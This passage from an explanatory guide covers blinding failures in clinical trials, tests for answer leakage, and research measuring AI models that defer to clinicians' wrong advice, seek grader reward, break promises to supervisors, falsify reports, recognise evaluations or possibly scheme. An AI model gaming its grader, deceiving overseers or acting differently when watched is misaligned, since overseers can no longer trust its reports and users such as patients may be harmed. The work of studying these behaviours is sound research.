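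| Grader of clarity | No | No | No |
| Analyst | Only after finishing the analysis | Yes | Yes |

As the analyst's row shows, an analyst who knows what result the developer hopes for could still choose the analysis that favours it, although coded names make that harder. If the preparer also answered the graders' questions during the work, the report should mention that too, because the preparer knew everything and could have passed on hints.

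## Check whether the blinding held

People can often work out hidden information without breaking any rules. A patient who feels sick after taking a tablet may conclude that it was not a placebo. A grader who has read fifty answers by one model may recognise its style in the next, even if the developer has replaced the model's name with a code. If one version of a model writes in bullet points and another in paragraphs, graders can tell which is which from the formatting. Clinical trial researchers have checked for this problem by asking participants to guess their treatment, but researchers disagree about what the guesses mean.

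### A drug that patients recognise

Trials of MDMA (ecstasy) show how badly blinding can fail. In *MDMA-assisted therapy for moderate to severe PTSD*, Mitchell, Ot’alora G. and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 104 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to MDMA or an inactive placebo. Both groups had the same therapy, including three eight-hour sessions on the drug or placebo. Scores on a standard symptom scale fell by an average of 23.7 points with MDMA and 14.8 with the placebo.

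The researchers took unusual care to blind the assessors who scored the symptoms. The assessors interviewed participants by video, met each one only once, and did not know the trial's design or how many sessions the person had had. The researchers also told participants not to tell the assessors which treatment they thought they were getting. But the assessors relied on what participants told them about their symptoms, and when the researchers asked participants to guess their treatment at the end of the trial, most had worked it out.

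| Group | Right | Wrong | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDMA (52 people) | 49 | 1 | 2 |
| Placebo (44 people) | 33 | 9 | 2 |

In the MDMA group, 79% of participants were certain which treatment they had received and were correct, compared with 43% of the placebo group. Nearly half of the participants had taken MDMA before the trial, so they may have known what to expect.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) called studies of MDMA "nearly impossible to blind" in a briefing document for its outside advisers. It thought the staff in the room could probably also tell who had taken the drug. People who knew they had taken MDMA might report more improvement because they expected it, and those who knew they had not might report less out of disappointment. The placebo group improved, so disappointment does not seem to have worsened symptoms overall, though it could have limited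 the improvement. The FDA's reviewers concluded that nobody could quantify the effect of unblinding on the result.

Mitchell and colleagues gave three reasons to think they had limited the effect of expectations. Some participants guessed their treatment wrong, those who left the placebo group did not all leave after the first session, and the two groups' scores had not yet diverged after that session. The first reason is weak, since 82 of 96 people guessed correctly. The third is better, because we might expect people who recognised the drug at once to report a benefit soon after. But the first dose was smaller than the later ones, and participants were surveyed only at the end, so nobody knows when they became sure. *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research*, a published reply, rejects these arguments and recommends measuring beliefs and expectations throughout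 a trial.

In June 2024, the advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the drug to be effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), many of them said that unblinding, expectations and the selection of participants made the results hard to interpret. The two who voted yes on effectiveness had similar concerns but thought the effect was too large to overlook.

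The FDA refused approval that August and published its letter in September 2025, as MAPS's *Statement on FDA’s Public Release of Complete Response Letter for MDMA-assisted Therapy* (2025) recounts. Psychedelic Alpha's *FDA Publishes Lykos Therapeutics’ MDMA Complete Response Letter (CRL)* lists three obstacles to approval: missing safety data, too little evidence that the benefit lasts, and possible bias in who took part. Unblinding is not among them, so it would be wrong to say that the FDA rejected MDMA because the blinding failed. In the letter, FDA (2025) recommended another randomised, double-blind trial with blinded long-term follow-up, which will be difficult with a drug that most participants recognise.

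Most psychedelic trials do not check their blinding. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a review of 112 randomised trials, fewer than a third of which did. It also describes how researchers attempted a fairer comparison by using antidepressant trials whose patients all knew what they were taking. They found no significant difference in depression between the psychedelic and antidepressant treatments. This suggests that unblinding may account for some of the apparent advantage of psychedelics, but the trials also differed in their patients and in how intensive the treatment was.

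### Bang's and James's indices

A percentage of correct guesses is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on how many people say they don't know. Bang's blinding index allows for this. For one arm of a trial, meaning one treatment group, it is:

(correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all respondents, including those who answer "don't know"

If 60 people guess correctly, 20 guess incorrectly and 20 are unsure, the index is (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.40. We would expect these answers if 40 people knew their treatment, 40 guessed at random and 20 were unsure. Random guessing gives an index of 0. The index is 1 if everyone is right and −1 if everyone is wrong.

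James's index is older and gives one figure for the whole trial. Its scale runs in the opposite direction, from 0 if everyone guesses correctly, through 0.5 for random guessing, to 1 if everyone is unsure. Let *u* be the share of people who are unsure. Among the rest, let *w* be the share who guess wrong and *c* the share expected to guess wrong by chance, and let *K* = (*w* − *c*) ÷ *c*. The index is then (1 + *u* + (1 − *u*)*K*) ÷ 2. "Don't know" answers count as evidence that blinding worked, while in Bang's index they only bring the figure closer to zero.

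The first three rows below are invented trials with 100 people in each arm, and the last uses the guesses from the MDMA trial.

| Answers | Bang, drug arm | Bang, placebo arm | James |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right, 20 wrong, 20 unsure in each arm | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40 right, 0 wrong, 60 unsure in each arm | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 80 guess drug, 20 guess placebo in each arm | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.50 |
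| MDMA trial | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

In the second row, everyone who guessed was right, yet James's index is above 0.5, which indicates blinding, because so many people were unsure. In the third, most people in both arms believe they are taking the drug, perhaps because they hope so. Their guesses contain no information about the real treatment, but the belief could still affect what they report. Bang's index shows this pattern because its values for the two arms have opposite signs.

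Some people who answer "don't know" do have a suspicion. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* describes a surgical trial with 13 people in each arm, where Bang's index was 0.15 in one arm and 0.31 in the other. When the researchers replaced the "don't know" answers with forced guesses, the figures became 0.38 and 0.08, so the arm that had seemed better blinded now seemed worse. In arms this small, a few answers can change the index a lot. It is worth asking everyone for a guess and, separately, how sure they are.

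### When a correct guess means that the treatment worked

Suppose a drug cures everyone and has no taste or side effects. Patients who recover will guess that they took the drug, patients who stay ill will guess that they took the placebo, and nearly all of them will be right. Bang's index will be close to 1 in both arms even though the blinding was perfect. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* explains that guesses at the end of a trial cannot be reliably distinguished from hunches about whether the treatment worked. For this reason, the 2010 version of CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, dropped the earlier recommendation to test whether blinding succeeded.

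A trial of pramipexole, a drug that acts on the brain's dopamine system, supports the objection. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, 26 of the 39 people on placebo guessed their treatment correctly, 8 guessed wrongly and 5 were unsure. Of the 26 who guessed correctly, 20 gave lack of improvement as a reason, and 8 of those 20 also mentioned having few or no side effects. In the drug group, 18 guessed correctly and 15 wrongly, and 11 of the 18 mentioned improvement.

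The researchers compared the 26 correct guesses with half of all 39 people, and the difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.053). This comparison counts the five unsure people as wrong guesses. Among the 34 who guessed, a result this uneven would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. The placebo group could tell they were on placebo, but most seem to have inferred it from how they felt rather than from a flaw in the blinding.

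Researchers who still want to test blinding can ask participants to guess their treatment before it has had time to work. In *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception*, volunteers guessed after each session whether they had taken a placebo, 10 micrograms of LSD or 20. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. At the end of the study they guessed again for all the sessions and were right 64% of the time, possibly because they could now compare sessions. Asking only at the end may therefore exaggerate how much people knew at the time. Asking early is harder when a drug works slowly. *Treatment guesses in the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study* (Jureidini, Moncrieff and colleagues, 2023) analysed guesses from week 6 of an antidepressant trial and outcomes from week 12, but some patients may already have felt better by week 6.

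Researchers can also ask people the reasons for their guesses, as the pramipexole researchers did. *Expectancy Effects* recommends separating unblinding caused by a treatment's benefits from unblinding caused by its side effects, so the survey's answer options have to distinguish the two. In the MDMA trial, 45 of 52 people in the drug group cited a "positive mental or emotional effect", which could mean relief from PTSD or the feeling of being on MDMA.

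Researchers can also ask people who see no outcomes to guess which treatment is the drug. A nurse who handles the tablets but never meets the patients cannot be influenced by their recovery, so if the nurse can tell which tablets contain the drug, the tablets must differ in some noticeable way. This check would not detect unblinding through side effects, because the nurse doesn't see the patients.

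A developer who asks graders to guess which model wrote an answer faces the same objection. A grader may attribute a good answer to the stronger model because it is good. It is better to have someone who does not know the correct answers guess before any scoring, and then explain the guess. If that person mentions the bullet points, the developer knows the formatting needs fixing.

### Use a probe to look for hidden answers

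A developer can also train a model, called a probe, to guess the hidden answer or the expert's opinion using only the permitted material.

The developer should choose the probe's input carefully, because a probe given a whole X-ray may recover the diagnosis from the image itself. To test whether the wording of a question reveals the answer, the developer should give the probe the wording without the X-ray. To test whether the material reveals the expert's opinion, the developer can score the probe on cases that the expert got wrong. If the probe reproduces those mistakes more often than chance, either the material contains a cue or the mistakes are predictable from the case itself.

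Suppose a probe reads the wording of 400 four-choice questions and picks the right answer to 128 of them, or 32%. Guessing would get about 25%. The standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 400), or 2.17 percentage points, so the probe is about 3.2 standard errors above chance. A guesser would score this high only about once in 1,000 attempts. The leak may still be small, because the probe could get this score if the wording fully revealed the answer to 9% of the questions and it guessed the rest.

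A probe can score above the 25% expected from random guessing without reading anything. If option B is correct in 32% of the questions, a probe that always chooses B will score 32%. The developer therefore needs a baseline from a second probe that sees everything except the suspected material.

Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) used a control of this kind in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*. They trained a small model to write hints for larger models that answer questions about photographs. The small model learned from hints written by GPT-5, whose prompt included the correct answers and instructions not to reveal them. The small model did not see the answers when it wrote new hints, but it could have learned to hint at the answer it thought was right.

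To check whether the hints revealed the answers, Hou and colleagues built probes of three strengths that saw neither the photograph nor the question. One set read only the four answer options, and another also read the hint. They tested the probes on 1,145 questions, using the hints written for each of three larger models. The probes scored 25 to 27% with the options alone and 22 to 30% with the hint, and the hint never significantly improved the score. The researchers also read 100 of the hints and found none that revealed the answer.

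They then tried stronger readers. They gave the larger models the question, the options and the hint, but not the photograph.

| Model | Question and options | Question, options and hint | Hint and photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 50.8% | 53.2% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49.0% | 53.5% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 50.7% | 54.4% | 88.1% |

All three models did slightly better with the hint. Across four sets of questions, accuracy rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 6 points. Hou and colleagues accept that the hints can contain a mild cue, but argue that the cue cannot explain most of the hints' benefit because the models did far worse without the photograph.

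A fairer test is to compare the gains with and without the photograph. The hint raised GPT-5 Nano's accuracy by 3.8 points whether or not the model could see the photograph. This does not mean that the cue explains the whole benefit, because the model got about half of the questions wrong without the photograph, which left many more errors for a weak cue to correct. Some of the gain may also be legitimate, since a hint is supposed to direct attention to what is in the picture. The researchers also checked questions that the hint writer itself answered wrongly. The larger models chose its wrong answer no more often with the hint than without it, which is good evidence that the hints were not simply passing on the writer's answers.

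### Why a weak probe proves little

The small probes found no cue in the hints, but larger models could use the hints. The comparison is not exact, because the larger models also saw the question. An auditor who had run only the small probes would still have concluded that the hints contained no cue. The small probes' results were also inconclusive, because the 95% intervals for the strongest of them extended to about 37%, which would be consistent with hints that completely gave away the answer to one question in six.

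The hints printed in the paper suggest what a probe might miss. One question asks whether three people sitting in a fire engine are visitors, customers, firefighters or passengers. The hint begins by contrasting firefighters with visitors, the right answer, so a reader who trusted the hint could rule out customers and passengers without seeing the photograph. The other two printed examples also contrast the right answer with one wrong option. All three are successes the researchers selected, so they do not show how common the pattern is.

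A probe that finds nothing shows only that this probe, with this much training, could not find a cue. The learner may still find one, because it may be much larger and have far more examples. The probe should be at least as capable as the learner and train on at least as much data. The developer should also check that the probe can find a known cue, for example by making a copy of the data in which the correct option is slightly longer than the others in one question out of ten. If the probe misses that cue, its failure to find one in the real data is very little evidence that the blinding held.

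### When people can predict what is hidden

Even if no cue remains, people may be able to predict the hidden information from what they can see. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (Fisher, 2020) examines this problem in studies that compare treated and untreated patients without random assignment. The analyst must choose how to adjust for differences between the groups, such as age. Standard advice is to hide the patients' outcomes until the analyst has fixed the method, so that the analyst can't choose the method that gives the result they prefer. Fisher argues that hiding the outcomes is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent this.

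If the outcomes are visible, an analyst who wants the treatment to look good can try every method and report the highest estimate. Hiding the outcomes may not stop the analyst from choosing a favorable method, because earlier studies often make it possible to predict each patient's outcome from age, medical history and treatment. The analyst can then try every method on the predictions and commit to the one that gives the highest estimate.

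Let ρ² be the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. Fisher proves that, under certain conditions, the blinded analyst's expected estimate is at least ρ times that of the analyst who sees everything. If the treatment does nothing, both estimates are entirely bias, so predictions that explain only 25% of the variation (ρ = 0.5) would preserve at least half of it. In simulations, Fisher also had the blinded analyst learn the predictions from a separate dataset. With at least 100 patients, the remaining share of the bias was similar to ρ² or larger, which in this example means roughly a quarter or more.

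Fisher describes an imaginary study of 500 vaccinated and 500 unvaccinated people to show that hiding outcomes is unnecessary. The analyst uses the ages and infections of 250 vaccinated people to choose age groups. The analyst then applies those groups to the other 250 vaccinated people and all the unvaccinated people to estimate how many of the vaccinated would have caught the disease without the vaccine. The final comparison is between this estimate and the actual infection rate among all 500 vaccinated people, so no outcomes are wasted. Exploring the first 250 people's data adds no bias, because the analyst never uses those people to calculate the estimate that depends on the age groups. It can still make the usual significance tests inaccurate.

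Fisher's case against blinding is mainly about self-interested analysts. An honest analyst may still be tempted to change a method after a surprising result, and hiding the outcomes prevents that. But training can lead a model to exploit a prediction without any motive. Even if a developer removes an expert's opinion from the input entirely, the model can still be rewarded for copying the expert's predictable errors.

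Splitting the data is useful for graders too. A developer can revise the grading rules while looking at one set of answers, then apply the final rules to another set.

### What to do after a failure

If side effects reveal who received a drug, researchers can use an active placebo, which imitates the side effects without treating the disease. The company developing MDMA considered using a low dose for this purpose, but participants in earlier trials had found 25 or 30 milligrams hard to tolerate, and some became more anxious. Seven people given 30 milligrams improved less than eight people in another trial who had the same therapists and an inactive placebo. These groups were tiny, but the difference points to a risk that a control will make patients worse and so make the drug look better. According to *Psychedelic assisted psychotherapy (2020–2025)*, no comparator fully reproduces the effects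 of a psychedelic.

With text, a developer can remove the difference instead of imitating it. If formatting reveals which model wrote an answer, a script can convert every answer to plain paragraphs. If style reveals it, another model can rewrite all the answers in one style. Rewriting can introduce or correct mistakes, so someone who is not grading should compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals. The developer then needs to run the probe again, because the changes can add a new cue, as placeholders did in the medical cases that Zhu and colleagues tested.

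New graders help if the old ones learned to recognise a model while grading. The developer can discard the affected scores and give each new grader only a few answers from each model, much as the MDMA trial allowed each assessor only one interview with a participant. This won't help if the new graders already know the model's style. An AI grader may recognise that style from training, even in a new conversation.

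When none of this is possible, the developer has to report how large the bias could be. *Expectancy Effects* recommends the Correct Guess Rate Curve, which statistically adjusts a trial's result for unblinding. Any such adjustment depends on assumptions about why people guessed correctly, so giving a range is safer. For graders, a test with random model names, like the one by Betley and colleagues, estimates the effect of complete unblinding, provided the graders believe the names. Partial recognition should usually have a smaller effect.

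A probe's score can give a similar range for a test. For the probe that got 32% on 400 questions, the 95% interval extends to about 37%. If each question either gives its answer away completely or not at all, up to 15% of the questions could be giveaways. A model that scores 80% on the test might have got all of those wrong without the cue, so the developer should report that its score without leakage could be as low as 65%. This range covers only cues the probe could find, and a stronger probe might widen it.

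## Test whether a trained model follows the overseer or the truth

A developer can test what a trained model follows by changing what the overseer seems to believe, keeping the facts the same, and measuring how much the model's output changes. Pfungst did this with the horse Hans when he deliberately moved at the wrong count. This cue-swap test goes further than the time-cut test or splitting the data by annotator, because those remove a cue or make it unfamiliar, while a swapped cue points the model toward a wrong answer.

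### How far an answer should move

A basic cue-swap test needs three versions of each case: the facts alone, the facts with a correct expert opinion, and the facts with a wrong one. The facts are worded identically in all three, so only the opinion can explain a systematic difference in the model's answers. In the expectancy control design, by contrast, the writer's belief can affect the wording of the whole case.

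A model can be right to change its answer after hearing an expert's opinion, because the opinion is evidence. Suppose a model gives diagnosis A a 70% chance and diagnosis B a 30% chance from the facts alone. An expert who is right 80% of the time in such cases then chooses B. The expert is four times as likely to choose B when B is true as when A is true, so the odds on A fall from 70:30 to 70:120, which is a 37% chance. A model that reports the truth as well as it can should now answer B. If the opinion came from someone guessing at random, the odds should stay at 70:30.

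A developer can attribute the same opinion to a specialist in one version of a prompt and to a coin toss in another. If the model shifts its answer just as much for the coin toss, it is repeating whatever is in its prompt. When the opinion comes from a real expert, it is useful to measure how much more often the model accepts correct opinions than incorrect ones.

### Doctors' opinions, right and wrong

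Lopez, Everett and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). They took 61 case reports published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* since January 2024 and removed the doctors' reasoning. They then tested eight models in 21 variants, many of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each variant had to list three to seven possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, then recommend next steps.

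| Condition | Doctor's list of diagnoses | Doctor's next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | None | None |
| Expert reasoning | The right diagnosis and plausible alternatives | Steps that led to the right diagnosis |
| Misleading reasoning | The same list without the right diagnosis | Steps an inexperienced doctor might suggest, some of them harmful |

The researchers instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor. They ran every case 20 times in each condition, which gave 1,220 answers per variant and condition.

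With expert reasoning, the right diagnosis appeared on the model's list more often in all 21 variants, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. With misleading reasoning, it appeared less often, by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 variants. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, listed the right diagnosis 29.8 points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate hardly changed.

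The gain of 20.4 points does not show that the expert helped the models reason, because the right diagnosis was on the expert's list and a model could have scored 100% by copying the list. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish better reasoning from copying when the model sees the answer. There are signs of both. With expert reasoning, the share of answers that contained at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, which suggests copying. But the models also ranked the right diagnosis first more often, which copying would not explain unless the order of the list revealed the answer.

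A developer could measure copying more directly by adding a plausible wrong diagnosis to the expert's list, then looking only at cases where the model, working alone, had listed neither the right diagnosis nor the added one. If the model adopted each one equally often after seeing the list, the gain would come mostly from copying.

The average loss of 5.4 points may understate the risk. The misleading list left out the right diagnosis but contained no argument against it, so a model could keep its own diagnosis and add the doctor's. Because the model could list up to seven diagnoses, the doctor's suggestions probably pushed out the right one only some of the time.

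The next steps are more worrying. Doctors rated how much harm each misleading step could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps rated potentially fatal in at least one of its 20 runs. Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning set to high, repeated 11.1%. A doctor may mistake such a recommendation for a second opinion because the model presents it as its own analysis.

These cases are published, so some of the models may have seen them in training. Lopez and colleagues found no consistent advantage on cases from before a model's training data ended. They also tested GPT-4o on six unpublished cases, using lists that 28 clinicians had written in an earlier study. The share of answers with at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

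### Giving way to right and wrong arguments

Lopez and colleagues then argued against the diagnosis each model had settled on. They counted how often a model with a wrong diagnosis accepted an argument for the right one, and how often a model with the right diagnosis accepted an argument for a plausible wrong one.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong | Difference in points |
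|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 without extended reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 18.9 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | About 20 |
| Qwen3 with extended reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 |

LLaMA and GPT-4o deferred to the doctor almost every time, whether or not the doctor was right. Qwen3 with extended reasoning would score very well on a test that used only wrong opinions, but it also rejected 88% of the correct arguments. A developer who trains a model to resist wrong opinions could also make it reject correct ones without noticing. The last column is a better guide than either rate alone, but it is still rough because the two rates come from different cases, and a model tends to be wrong on the harder ones.

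The form of the argument also mattered, but its effect differed between models. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up the right diagnosis 16.5% of the time when the doctor only asserted a wrong one, and 45.7% of the time when the doctor gave reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it up 73.9% of the time after a bare assertion and 42.9% of the time when given reasons. An auditor who tests only one form could badly misjudge how easily a model abandons a correct diagnosis.

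### Which remedies worked

The simplest remedy was to put a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the doctor's notes. Lopez and colleagues tried it on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, where misleading notes had lowered scores by 10.4, 3.2 and 2.9 points. The statement restored those points in all three models and preserved the gain from expert notes. But it did little to move the right diagnosis back to first place in GPT-5 and Gemini, and GPT-5 kept repeating many of the most dangerous next steps.

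Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept 73.1% of the helpful steps. The filter works only when a model copies a harmful step occasionally. GPT-4o and LLaMA repeated about 30% of the potentially fatal steps in most of their runs, so the filter did not remove them.

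More reasoning before the answer made GPT-5 and Qwen3 less sensitive to misleading notes, but the Claude models showed no clear pattern. For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues also recommend having the model give its own diagnosis before it sees the doctor's, which amounts to sequential unmasking.

These remedies change how people use a model but not its tendency to defer. Lopez and colleagues think a lasting solution needs different training. They also couldn't determine where the tendency came from, because they tested finished models and had no earlier versions to compare them with.

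### When a model suspects a test

A prompt can reveal that a model follows its grader over the user if it describes a grader that rewards something other than what the user asks for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training. A user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model returned an even number.

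If the model had given an odd number, the tester would have learned much less, because a capable model may disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt, or recognise the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues saw one model choose what users preferred because graders would reward that choice. Another model, GPT-5.5, treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. A model that simply wanted to help the user would have written the same code, so the code is not evidence of which kind of model the tester has.

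The doctors' notes are less likely to make a model suspicious, since people often put such notes into prompts. But the more a model knows about how developers test models, the less they can conclude from its good behaviour in a prompt-based test.

Reading the model's reasoning only partly helps. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42% of transcripts but mentioned the grader in only 30 to 32%, so they took at least some of those actions without mentioning it.

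### Train two copies on opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained the belief into the model instead of putting it in the prompt. They used synthetic documents, which another AI model writes as though some false claim were true.

They began with choices of programming style that have no right answer. For example, a programmer can build a list in Python with a one-line list comprehension or with a loop. The other choices were between single and double quotation marks, and between handling an error and letting the program stop.

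Next, the researchers invented a world in which OpenAI's automated grader rewards one of two styles and a second authority, such as users, prefers the other. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents for each authority, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described what each authority preferred but never how AI models behave, because a model might otherwise imitate that behaviour without caring about the grader.

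They trained one copy of the model on these documents. They trained another copy on a set with the preferences reversed, so that the grader wanted loops and the users wanted list comprehensions. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers counted how often each copy used list comprehensions. The grader gap is:

(rate of list comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops) − (rate of list comprehensions when users want them and the grader wants loops)

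If the copies use list comprehensions in 90% and 20% of their programs, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows neither the grader nor users has a gap of zero, and one that follows users has a negative gap. A habit both copies share, such as a tendency to use list comprehensions, cancels out.

Højmark and colleagues used log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, instead of percentage points for averages across tasks. A rate that starts at 95% can rise only 5 points, so a strong preference could look weak in percentage points.

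The test uses two authorities because a model may assume that everyone wants the same thing. In early experiments with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional European law favoured list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it used list comprehensions. The shift was about the same whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell whom the model was trying to please. When the documents give the two authorities opposite preferences, the model has to choose between them.

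The researchers also compared pairs that left out the grader, such as users against leadership. If a later version of a model were simply better at learning from documents, the gaps for these pairs should grow too.

### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run that taught o3 to solve problems and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

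On average, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints for every pair that included the grader, and changed comparatively little for the other pairs. The growth was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

The next experiment used honesty instead of programming style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it cannot finish the job without the tool. Documents taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse.

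| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew almost fivefold. The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report.

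The late checkpoint broke promises about 87% of the time before it had learned from any documents, so the 87% measured afterward doesn't show that the documents taught it to. Believing that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate to 9%. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the two copies is more informative than looking at either alone, because an auditor who saw only the 9% would have concluded that the late model was honest.

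The documents described situations much like those in the test, so the experiment does not show how far the effect would extend to other kinds of dishonesty. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the rates are weak evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released.

### Check the test on models with known preferences

A large grader gap could come from a flaw in the method, for example if the documents about graders were more persuasive than the others. Højmark and colleagues checked for such flaws on three models, each trained to please a different known authority: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. All three models began as gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

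On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each of the three models had learned to please. The model trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, the model that had learned to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and that training had moved it towards users.

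That explanation is plausible. If a model trained to please users can have a small gap in the grader's favour, then one measurement of a small positive gap in an unknown model does not prove that it prefers the grader. Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint is safer, because a constant bias in the method affects both.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests to get a higher reward. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account, adds that a cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, moved far less, which matched Redwood's view that Kimi had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

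The grader gap may not grow during training in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training probably differed from o3's in many ways, and a smaller replication could miss a real effect. For now, the evidence that reinforcement learning increases the grader gap comes mainly from one company's training run.

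### How reward-seeking could arise

Demand characteristics, the cues from which people guess an experiment's purpose, could also help explain how reward-seeking arises in AI models. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has been trained on text about graders, reward models and safety tests. During reinforcement learning, it sometimes reasons about what the grader will reward. Because no grader is perfect, this reasoning sometimes earns more reward than simply doing the task, so training makes it more common. This can happen even if the model never sought reward before and nobody meant to reward the reasoning.

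Earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI on the same o3 run fits this account. The model mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 2.0% of transcripts at an early checkpoint and 20.6% at a late one. In some transcripts, it tried to recall similar tests and work out what their designers wanted to measure.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a behaviour's growth during training might depend on how common it is at the start and how much it is rewarded. Let *g* be the number of standard deviations by which the behaviour's reward exceeds the reward for the alternatives. Training makes the behaviour more common if *g* is positive, makes it less common if *g* is negative, and has little effect if *g* is close to zero. A related equation predicted the reward gains of 318 training runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

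In the demand-characteristics account, the model starts with the behaviour because of what it has read, and the grader's flaws make *g* positive. The rise from 2.0% to 20.6% multiplies the odds by about 13. If the advantage stayed constant, the same amount of training again would multiply the odds by another 13 and bring the share to about 77%. This is not a forecast for o3, since the advantage may change during training, but it illustrates how a habit that seems rare early on can become common without any change in the training.

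*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) gives some independent support. It found that Olmo 3 mentioned evaluation only about 1% of the time during its initial training on text, so knowing about evaluations was not enough to make the model talk about them. The rate rose when developers trained the model on example answers, collapsed when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled it. Since vigji found no growth in the grader gap in the same family of models, a model may talk about evaluation more without obeying the grader more.

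### Does the model have goals of its own?

A more alarming interpretation of the same o3 transcripts is that the model is scheming, which means pleasing its grader so that developers leave its own goals unchanged or give it more influence. A scheming model could produce the same reasoning about evaluation, and the same grader gap, as a model that has only learned that such reasoning is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both cases.

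*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argues that the correct interpretation of o3 is "we can't tell what it is". It disagrees with the many people who first saw o3's reasoning, concluded that the model was a reward-on-the-episode seeker, and found it less concerning for that reason. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses that term for a model that chooses whatever earns more reward in the current training episode.

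The two explanations make different predictions about a model that believes nobody is evaluating it. A model that had only learned a useful habit should reason less about evaluation and do the task, while a scheming model should keep pursuing its goals, perhaps more openly. But it is difficult to convince the model that it isn't being evaluated. The late o3 checkpoint often reasoned at length about what a situation was really testing, and telling it that no test was under way could make it more suspicious. Training the model on documents to instill this belief might work better, but a developer would first have to show that the model had accepted it.

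Whether a model has a habit of guessing what graders want or has goals of its own matters less to an auditor deciding whether to trust its answers than to someone choosing a remedy. In either case, good answers given while a grader is watching do not show what the model will do when it thinks the grader is absent or easy to fool. The choice of remedy depends more on the difference, because a more accurate grader would reduce the reward for guessing what graders want but would not remove goals the model already has.

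### More varied training may make it worse

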